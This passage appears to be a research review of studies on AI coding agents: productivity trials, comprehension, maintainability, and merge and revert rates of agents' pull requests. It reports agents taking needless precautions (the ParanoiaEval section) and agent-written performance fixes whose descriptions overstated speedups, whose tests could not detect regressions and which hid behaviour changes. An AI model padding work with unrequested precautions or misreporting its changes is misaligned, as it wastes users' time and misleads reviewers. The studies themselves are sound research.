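By August 2025 many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and METR began a larger trial. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

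| Developers | When the trial began | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports the last two results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%, where the minus sign means less time. Some readers have taken the sign to mean more time. State of AI's *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, for example, describes the new recruits' result as a slowdown that had shrunk to 4%. Other people have announced an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR considers the data too compromised for a reliable estimate. The intervals for both results also include zero.

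METR worries most about which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing number of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. METR had cut the pay from $150, which probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

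Suppose a developer has ten issues, each of which would take four hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so it saves 20% overall. If she leaves two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%, and if she leaves out all four, it falls to zero. The issues she submits are still randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so the result is correct for those issues, but they no longer represent her ordinary work.

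Problems also arose after the coin flip. Developers were less likely to complete a task when they had to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks that remain make working without it look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of task because they had agents, so the time saved may exceed the value gained. These problems don't all bias the results in the same direction, but METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's real benefit to these developers.

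*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that AI would have helped with it about as much as it did in the most favourable cases. TFD does not offer 20% as a best guess, and the data cannot confirm the assumption behind it.

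METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Both judgments seem right. The result for the ten returning developers suggests an improvement, since its confidence interval barely overlaps with the one from the first trial. But six of the original sixteen did not return, and the developers who most disliked working without AI had the most reason not to.

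### Understanding the code afterwards

Developers may have to review or repair an agent's code, which is harder if they never understood it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar Python library. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards without finishing significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may exist because weaker programmers delegated more. Anthropic, which published the research, sells a coding agent and had no commercial reason to want this result.

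In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. The study had no group without AI because the researchers expected students in such a group to use ChatGPT anyway.

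Students who used the agent built a more accurate page in less time. They then scored much lower on twelve unannounced questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. With the agent, beginners built pages as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students but understood their code less well.

In the final part, every student had to extend their page using only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the better code they started with, because the advantage reverses in a statistical model that holds the first task's score constant. This adjusted result is weaker evidence because the first score itself depended on which tool a student had. A chatbot user whose page was as good as an agent user's was probably the stronger programmer, and a short quiz on prior knowledge can only partly correct for that. The study therefore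 shows that the agent reduced understanding, but it does not show that this made the next task harder.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) describes an experiment with a larger mix of 35 students, academics and professional developers. Participants wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat model. For a third piece, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them.

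| Code | Average time to write it | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with the chat model | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | Not applicable | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

Participants took about 22% less time to find each error in code they had written by hand than in code from the model, with an interval from roughly 1% to 38%. They were still much quicker with the model's code than with code they had never seen. On a program this small, using the model looks worthwhile, since it saved ten minutes of writing and added about 30 seconds to the search for errors. But developers may have to recover their understanding many times over the life of a program, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs. Participants also didn't obviously spend the time they saved on checking.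 Screen recordings showed similar amounts of testing with and without the model, and ten participants admitted to checking its code only superficially.

One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked what the point of learning all this was if AI could build it. The three studies don't answer that question, because each measured understanding without an agent's help. If an agent can also make the next change, a lower quiz score may not matter much to the developer. It matters more when the agent gets stuck or makes a mistake that only someone who understands the code would notice.

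### Trials when nobody wants to work without AI

An employer can require developers to work without AI, which METR had trouble getting them to do for pay. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), registered in August 2026, describes a one-day trial at an Indian IT services company. The trial had randomised 6,806 employees, of whom about 5,000 were expected to attend. One group would work without AI, another with Copilot limited to Claude Haiku, a small model, and a third with Copilot and stronger Claude models as well. The company removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning. The code is graded by unit tests that participants cannot see. The registration gives no results.

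This largely prevents people from withholding tasks, though employees could still stay at home. But people who have worked with AI for a year and lose it one morning may do worse than people who never relied on it, so the trial could overstate what AI adds to a developer's abilities. The choice of tasks biases the estimate in the other direction, because the researchers dropped any task that the strongest model, working from the written assignment, solved on its first attempt. Employees who can't program are never in the group without AI, and the analysis sets their score without it to zero.

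The trial also varies the form of the requirements. Each participant receives half of the tasks as a precise specification and half as an interview in which a non-technical colleague explains what the software should do. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less with the interviews. The result would be useful but limited evidence of how much of the work before coding a team can delegate, because the interviews contain everything needed to pass the tests, so participants don't have to notice missing information and ask for it.

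A single day of testing may also be too short. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four programmers of industrial robots on two days, eight weeks apart. Each programmer did every type of task once by hand and once with Claude Code running an open-weight model, which the company could host itself. The agent made them more productive only on highly repetitive code. But their results with it improved by the second day, after they had gained some practice and the researchers had given the agent the robot language's manual and a file of project rules. A study of four people can't show how large such an effect is or which change caused it.

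Researchers can also give everyone AI and randomise which kind, as Chen and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues did. Developers are more likely to accept this, and it suits a team choosing between tools, but it can't show how much either tool helps compared with working by hand. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't swap for others. It could also randomise whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up.

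Without a comparison group, estimates tend to be larger and harder to trust. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) reported in May thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest figures of any group. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers' work with Codex would have taken by hand, but warned that such figures overstate the gain because people without AI would have built less. Researchers also struggle to agree on a measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five.

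### Why the results don't cover agent systems

None of these trials asked developers to build an agent system. The participants fixed bugs, wrote short programs, made a board game or moved a robot's arm. Some of METR's 143 repositories may contain agent systems, but METR gives no separate estimate for them.

The trials' outcome measures would also be hard to apply to building agents. In most of the trials, work ends when a maintainer merges the change or the code passes its tests, so researchers can compare times or scores. Two developers might each build the bakery's refund agent in an afternoon and pass the same unit tests, yet one agent might handle 95% of new complaints correctly and the other 70%. A trial of agent building would have to run an eval on each finished agent and decide in advance how to weigh a better success rate against another day of work.

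Such a trial would also need many developers. Running one agent on 300 complaints gives a good estimate of its success rate, but that agent is only one example of what a developer with a particular tool might build. Tests of understanding would need to change as well. Oertel and colleagues could plant an error in a line of Java and ask its author to find it, but when the refund agent misreads a complaint, there may be no faulty line.

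## Experiments on code quality and maintenance

Oertel and colleagues asked people to find errors in code they had just written. In a working project, though, somebody else may have to change the code months later. To make that easier, programmers keep functions short, choose descriptive names and avoid copying the same logic into several places. Neglecting these habits creates extra work later, which programmers call technical debt. But the habits suit human readers, who have limited time and memory. A model can read a 2,000-line function in seconds, so it isn't obvious that the habits still matter once agents read and write the code.

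### Clean and messy copies of the same program

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, May 2026) reports an experiment that varied the code while keeping the agent and its task the same. The experiment needed pairs of codebases that behaved identically and differed only in cleanliness. Such pairs hardly exist, so the researchers used agents to make six. They counted a codebase as cleaner if SonarQube, a tool that scans code for rule violations, found fewer violations in it. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

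Three pairs began as clean private code from SonarSource, which the model can't have seen in training. An agent made each codebase worse by folding small functions into larger ones, duplicating logic and adding code that never ran. The aim was to produce code that a team without code review might plausibly have written. One codebase went from 94 violations to 2,825. The other three pairs began as open-source projects, and an agent fixed most of the violations that SonarQube listed. In both cases the agents reran the tests to check that the program's behavior hadn't changed.

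Trivedi and Schmitt then prepared 33 tasks. Each task description covered only what a user of the program would see, so the agent had to find the relevant files itself. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each side. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean side and 92.1% on the messy side.

The researchers measured effort mainly in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which providers usually charge for. They also counted how often the agent reopened a file it had already edited.

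| Tasks | Number | Test pass rate on clean code | Input tokens | Edited files reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 0.9 points lower | 7% fewer | 34% less often |
| Spanning several modules | 14 | 2.6 points lower | 11% fewer | 51% less often |
| In one dense piece of code | 13 | 0.1 points higher | 2% more | 20% less often |
| Controls, in code identical on both sides | 6 | No change | 4% more | 75% less often |

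(The last figure comes from just three reopenings in a single task.)

The reduction in tokens is small compared with the noise. Input tokens differed by 4% even on the control tasks, and the highest token count among ten identical runs was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Excluding the control tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on clean code in 16 tasks and more in 11. The drop in reopened files is more convincing, since it occurred in all six pairs. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret reopening as a sign that the agent was unsure of its earlier edit.

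Breaking up a long function helped when it made the relevant code easier to find. In one project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each, and an agent adding a feature there used 35% fewer input tokens. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the main function but left that function unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

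*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 465 agent-written pull requests, it finds an association between the number of tokens an agent uses to review them and CodeHealth, a score that falls when code contains patterns people find hard to follow. The association may not be causal, since pull requests with poor code may differ in other ways too.

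### Building on an agent's code

Trivedi and Schmitt made sure that both versions of a program behaved the same, but an agent's code may also behave differently from a person's in ways that the tests miss. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took real issues from four benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the relevant functions. An agent rewrote them from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the issue. The same model then tried to solve the issue twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's.

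The four models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On the 406 issues that passed this filter for every model, their solve rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower on average when they started from agent code. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on one benchmark. Four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark showed no drop. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

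Patel and colleagues then examined the cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. When the agent's first piece of code had changed error handling or input checks, the odds that the successful attempt was the one on human code were 1.83 times as high (confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). The complexity and length of the agent's code did not predict which attempt succeeded.

Suppose the bakery's function for working out baking days raises an error when its calendar is missing, while an agent's rewrite returns an empty list. All the tests pass because none removes the calendar, but a later change that relies on the error will fail. Patel and colleagues used a model to trace failures back to such differences, but it succeeded for only about a fifth of the failures it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained. The study's design may also favour human code, because the tests for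 the second step come from projects that grew out of the developers' version, and the models may have seen that version in training.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) offered a more specific explanation. The team built 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, almost the same as the average difference in Patel and colleagues' experiment. When every earlier test also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points.

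When agents built on their own earlier code, two-thirds of the codebases they started from already failed a test from an earlier task. In one project, an agent split input into lines incorrectly in the first task and reused the faulty logic in the second, a task it had solved when it started from the developers' code. The disadvantage of building on their own code disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

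This suggests that unrepaired mistakes are the main problem, and that working agent code is about as easy to extend as a developer's. But the agent code in Patel and colleagues' experiment had also passed the existing tests, and the models still did worse on it. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' hidden tests checked the stated requirements of each earlier task, while a project's existing tests can easily miss an altered error. The changes in Pan and colleagues' sequences were also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, so they gave little opportunity for bad design.

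### When people make the next change

*Echoes of AI* by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, about half of them added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 other participants each received one of the working solutions at random and extended it without AI.

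Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to finish, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the result is compatible with a large speedup, no effect or a moderate slowdown. CodeHealth scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 8.49 for the AI-assisted group and 8.44 for the other group. Participants who inherited AI-assisted code made complicated methods worse more often (55% against 31%), but they also removed such methods more often (20% against 9%).

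The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Borg and colleagues recruited fewer than the 128 people they wanted for the second phase. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and many of the recorded times are estimates that participants made later. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company that developed CodeHealth.

The tools are a more serious limitation. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, when participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Nobody handed the whole task to an agent, so a developer guided the AI throughout. Borg and colleagues also gave later participants only solutions that passed the acceptance tests. The lack of a clear difference fits Pan and colleagues' result for code that passes its tests, but it can't show how people cope with unreviewed code from a current agent.

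### An agent that keeps extending its own program

Poor design may not matter until code has been changed more than once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. The agent writes the first version from scratch, then extends it as new requirements arrive. It never sees the tests, and each stage starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent has to work from the existing code.

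Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the code's complexity is concentrated in a few functions. A function's "mass" is the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with 16 paths and eight 25-line functions with four paths each. The large function has a mass of 160, and the small ones have a combined mass of 160, so the program's erosion is 0.5.

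Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, though a larger program would probably cost more to extend even if the agent had written it well.

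Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. It also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but much more slowly than in the agents' code. The comparison is a little unfair because the standard prompt asked agents only to solve the problem, and nobody reviewed their work. When a prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test, including those from earlier stages, also fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models that Orlanski and colleagues tested with such prompts, the code started cleaner but generally deteriorated at about the same rate as without them.

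Newer models have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. GPT-6 Astra has the best score, 16.3%, on the *SlopCode Bench* results page from Snorkel AI, which funds the benchmark. Astra's verbosity in that run was 0.16, below the human projects' average of 0.19, but its erosion was 0.56. Its code was less repetitive than earlier models' code but still had too much logic in a few large functions.

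### Precautions nobody needs

Agents also spend effort guarding against problems that can't occur. For example, there is no reason to back up data before deleting it if the project's files show that a script can regenerate it. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 200 pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. One task in each pair includes a fact that makes a precaution pointless, and the other omits or reverses it. The experiment covered eight models and 9,600 runs in total.

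Agents still took the needless precaution in 24% of runs when the fact was present, compared with 48% when it was absent. The rate ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 59% for Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5 completed more of the tasks. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with needless precautions passed. Twenty experienced developers rated a sample of successful runs without knowing which contained needless precautions. They would have accepted, without changes, 38% of the runs with needless precautions and 78% of the others.

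Agents did less excessive work when given explicit limits. When the instructions stated how much testing to do, for example, the share of runs with excessive work fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. Evidence that a check was handled elsewhere, such as a server that already runs the full tests, made almost no difference. The benchmark counts needless precautions but not missing ones, so a low score doesn't prove good judgement. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, took few precautions even when nothing indicated that they were needless.

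In Patel and colleagues' experiment, extra input checks were also among the changes that predicted later failures. Needless defensive code might therefore do harm beyond adding clutter, but neither group tested this directly.

### Why these results can all hold

Messy code can make an agent work harder without stopping it from finishing. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Claude Code passed more than 90% of the tests, so it could evidently work through the messy versions, though it reopened more files. The extra work might cause failures on harder tasks or under tighter limits. Patel and colleagues' agents had at most 250 steps and $3 per attempt, and solved far fewer of their tasks. Even there, complexity did not predict failure, which fits Trivedi and Schmitt's finding that style alone made little difference to completion.

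The number of changes in an experiment also matters. A mistake in the first change does no further damage if the experiment ends there, but an agent that extends its own program for eight stages has to build on code that contains the mistake. In SlopCodeBench, old mistakes accumulate while the requirements grow, so its results can't show how much of the later failure comes from bad structure.

Whether a person or an agent takes over the code also matters. Borg and colleagues' participants could recognise a strange design and reorganise it, and some spent hours doing so. An agent may be less likely to do this, but boredom doesn't affect how it reads a repetitive file. No one in these experiments maintained code that a current agent had written alone. Patel and colleagues considered testing this but would have needed too many developers.

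### Which practices the experiments support

The best-supported practice is to keep the tests from every earlier change and run them all before accepting a new change. Pan and colleagues' agents never saw the hidden tests, even after a task was over, whereas a well-run project adds each change's tests to the codebase so that the next agent can run them and find faults. Reviewers also have some reason to look closely at error handling and input checks, where an agent's code may pass every test but still differ from what the project expects.

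The case for clean code is weaker. Clean code seems to save an agent some work, especially when a change crosses several modules, but a team that reorganises a large codebase only to reduce its token bill may never recover the cost. In most projects people still have to read the code, and these experiments give no reason to make that harder. Telling an agent when to stop checking takes little effort and appears to work.

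The effect of architecture remains largely untested. Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately gave both sides of each pair the same architecture, and Orlanski and colleagues let agents choose the architecture but did not compare good choices with poor ones. None of the experiments randomised code review, followed a codebase for years or counted how often maintainers of live projects revert agents' changes.

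It is also unclear how far these results apply to agent systems. Tidy code would probably make the bakery's refund tool easier for a coding agent to change. But the model's instructions on when to offer a refund can also become long and repetitive, and none of these researchers measured whether tidying those instructions makes the next change safer.

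## Records of agents' pull requests: which tasks get merged

The experiments on maintenance used tasks that researchers had prepared. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, has a public record of agents' ordinary work, including which tasks people gave to a coding agent, whether maintainers merged the result and what happened to the code afterwards. But nobody assigned these tasks at random, so a difference in merge rates can come from the agent, the task or the people who submit and review the pull request.

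### How to recognise an agent's pull request

Most of the research draws on one dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests, collected up to 1 August 2025, by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. (Copilot here means GitHub's coding agent, not the autocomplete tool in the early trials.) Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. This subset also includes reviews, comments and a task label that a GPT model assigned, such as "fix" or "docs". No label covers work on a prompt or an eval, so a change to the instructions of the bakery's refund agent could get any of several labels.

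Some agents' pull requests are easy to identify. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) explains that Devin opens them from its own bot account, while Codex usually works under a developer's account but starts its branch names with "codex/". Other signs, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), are labels added by the agent's platform and the authorship data attached to each commit. These signs show that somebody used an agent, but not who wrote each line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests, which found that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% and that 6.2% were really a person's work.

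The signs also miss pull requests from people who use an agent without leaving a trace. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) identifies 27,842 of these "silent" pull requests in code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of them, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests. But within the same repository, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for silent pull requests than for human ones. The silent ones evidently came more often from projects with very high merge rates, which is a problem for any comparison that pools repositories.

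### Merge rates by task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers had merged 71% of the 33,596 pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept only 7,156 of them, all closed, from projects with permissive licences, and with at least one review or comment from someone other than the author.

| Task | Merged, all pull requests | Merged, those with a review or comment |
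|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 82% |
| Continuous integration (automatic builds and tests) | 79% | 75% |
| Writing tests | 79% | 62% |
| Build configuration | 74% | 73% |
| New features | 71% | 66% |
| Refactoring | 70% | 71% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 69% | 84% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 66% |
| Performance | 55% | 55% |

(In the middle column, the figures for tests, features, refactoring and chores are calculated from the rates for each agent in Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*.)

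In both columns, documentation has a high merge rate and performance work a low one. The order of the other tasks is less stable. The rate for tests is 17 points lower when only pull requests that someone else looked at are counted, probably because Codex wrote 2,029 of the 2,356 test changes. Projects merged 84% of those, and 98.2% of all Codex pull requests have no recorded review comments. The high rate for tests may therefore reflect how people use Codex more than how well agents write tests. The rate for chores is higher among the reviewed pull requests, and neither group explains why.

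Merge rates differ at least as much between agents as between tasks. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 43% of Copilot's. Among pull requests that received a review or comment, the figures were 78% and 68%, a gap of 10 points instead of 40. Developers who run Codex can often merge its pull requests themselves, whereas Copilot works from a bot account and needs someone else to accept its work. On bug fixes, Codex's rate was 83% and Devin's 46%, a wider gap than between any two tasks. Pinna and colleagues nevertheless consider the task more important than the agent, citing the 29-point difference in merge rates between chores and performance fixes. Devin was the only agent whose rate rose steadily, from roughly 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even as new features made up a larger share of its work.

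The pattern also varies between kinds of software. Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS Development*, examined 2,901 pull requests in 193 mobile projects. Android projects accepted 71% and iOS projects 64%. Khan and colleagues suggest that Apple's stricter design guidelines may explain the difference, but they didn't test this. Android projects accepted 77% of Codex's pull requests and 28% of Copilot's. The differences between agents on iOS were not statistically significant, possibly only because the iOS sample was smaller (547 pull requests). Bug fixes were among the more successful tasks on Android and build changes among the less successful, roughly the reverse of the general ranking.

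### Why pull requests go unmerged

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for each rejection, except for 38 that had disappeared from GitHub. In 228 cases, no person had meaningfully responded before the pull request closed. Another 142 duplicated another pull request, and 99 failed the project's automatic builds or tests. In 24 cases, the maintainers did not want the feature. Only 19 were rejected mainly because the code was wrong, and 15 because it was incomplete.

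Larger pull requests are also less likely to be merged. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one is larger nearly 60% of the time. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

A low merge rate can therefore make agents look worse than they are. A duplicate may be good work, since a developer can ask for several attempts and keep one. Some pull requests in the sample were experiments, with titles like "testing DO NOT MERGE". *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Pull requests that get no response are harder to interpret, because maintainers may have had no time for them or may have judged at a glance that they weren't worth reading.

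### Performance fixes that nobody measured

A merge rate can also make agents look better than they are. Performance fixes are a good test of this because an outsider can run the changed program to check whether it is faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 1,262 such fixes by six agents in a later version of AIDev that runs to October 2025. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 that were no longer open. The other 480 were rejected. Of the discussions of these rejected fixes, 61% contained no reason for the rejection, and a reviewer had asked for a measurement in only 13 of the 480 discussions.

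Qi and colleagues then reran 30 merged fixes, timing each program before and after the change at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the improvement their descriptions claimed. Three made the program faster but by less than claimed, six made no real difference and three made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in a way the description left out. One altered a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, so that a blocked client could get back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

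The tests that came with the fixes did little to show that the fixes worked. In 17 of the 28 merged fixes whose tests could run on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the fix did anything. In another fix, Copilot added a test that gave a function 100 milliseconds to finish. The function had taken about 41 microseconds before the change, so the test would have passed even if the change had made the function 2,000 times slower.

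The two-fifths failure rate may not hold for all merged performance fixes, because Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which favours small changes whose benefit easily vanishes. They also reran 23 rejected fixes with a simpler method, and the claimed speed-up held in six. The merged and rejected samples differ in how they were selected and measured, so comparing them can't show whether maintainers kept the better fixes.

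Often no second person was involved. When people used Codex, Cursor or Claude Code under their own accounts, they made between 81% and 95% of the merges themselves. Of 306 fixes that people merged for their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges have no written comment from anyone, though a developer may test a change without writing anything down. The owner of an audio library merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The new code was meant to skip a calculation when the audio hadn't changed, but it never stored the earlier audio for comparison, so the calculation still ran every time.

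### Acceptance and a repository's history with agents

The best predictor of whether a project would merge a performance fix was its record of merging earlier agent pull requests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The acceptance rate was 37% for agents new to the project and 70% for agents with at least 20 merged pull requests there. Qi and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the kind of test in the fix. Attaching a measurement also made no detectable difference after they controlled for the agent and other factors.

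The code still mattered somewhat. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held when comparing fixes by the same agent or in the same repository. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Without being told the outcomes, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the other was more complicated than the problem required. Some of these public pull requests may have been in the model's training data, which weakens the result a little.

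Projects may differ in how readily they merge agents' work for reasons other than prejudice for or against agents. Some may have people who write clearer tasks, and some consist largely of one developer who merges whatever their own agent produces. But occasionally two authors submit the same change. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that were duplicating text in a model's prompt. An automated review arrived two minutes later, but no person approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

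To find where such differences arise, Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all from Devin, with 953 human ones in five projects. The projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Once someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the merge rate was about 95% in both groups. Human authors, however, could often merge their own work without approval. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people, so the large gap in overall merge rates is partly due to differences in who is allowed to merge.

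### What happens to the code after a merge

Faulty code that gets merged has to be repaired or removed later. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests by agents and people and checked whether the merged ones were reverted, or undone by a later commit, within 90 days.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
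| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ reliably from the human rate. They range from about half that rate to 1.3 times it. Kraishan also counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and divided that count by the number of lines in the pull request. By this measure, no agent's code needed more maintenance than people's.

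Both measures are rough. Dividing by lines makes large pull requests look better, because the count of later commits covers one file while the line count covers them all. Claude Code had by far the lowest figure per line, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Without the division, most agents' pull requests still had no more later commits than people's did, and Codex's had very slightly more. Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the same file. This search misses code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count reverts of unrelated changes to a file that is edited often. The human pull requests came from only 810 of the repositories, while the agents' revert rates cover many more.

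Rahman, Begoug and Shihab examined how much such choices matter by following 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and analysing them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis. Devin's code seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. But many lines in one repository change together in the same commit, and when the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

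About a quarter of the later changes fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original code. People still made 88% of the later changes to agents' code. However, Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. Overall, the evidence is against a large maintenance burden from merged agent code, but a small one, like the disadvantage in the laboratory experiments, could easily go undetected in records this noisy.

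### What reviewers have to point out

Reviewers can also supply knowledge that an agent lacks, as the bakery's reviewer did when they noticed that a function for baking days already existed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often this happens in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026. A program checked whether each comment named a function, file or other item that was already in the repository but outside the proposed change. In one example, a reviewer told an agent that its documentation should feature a more commonly used function.

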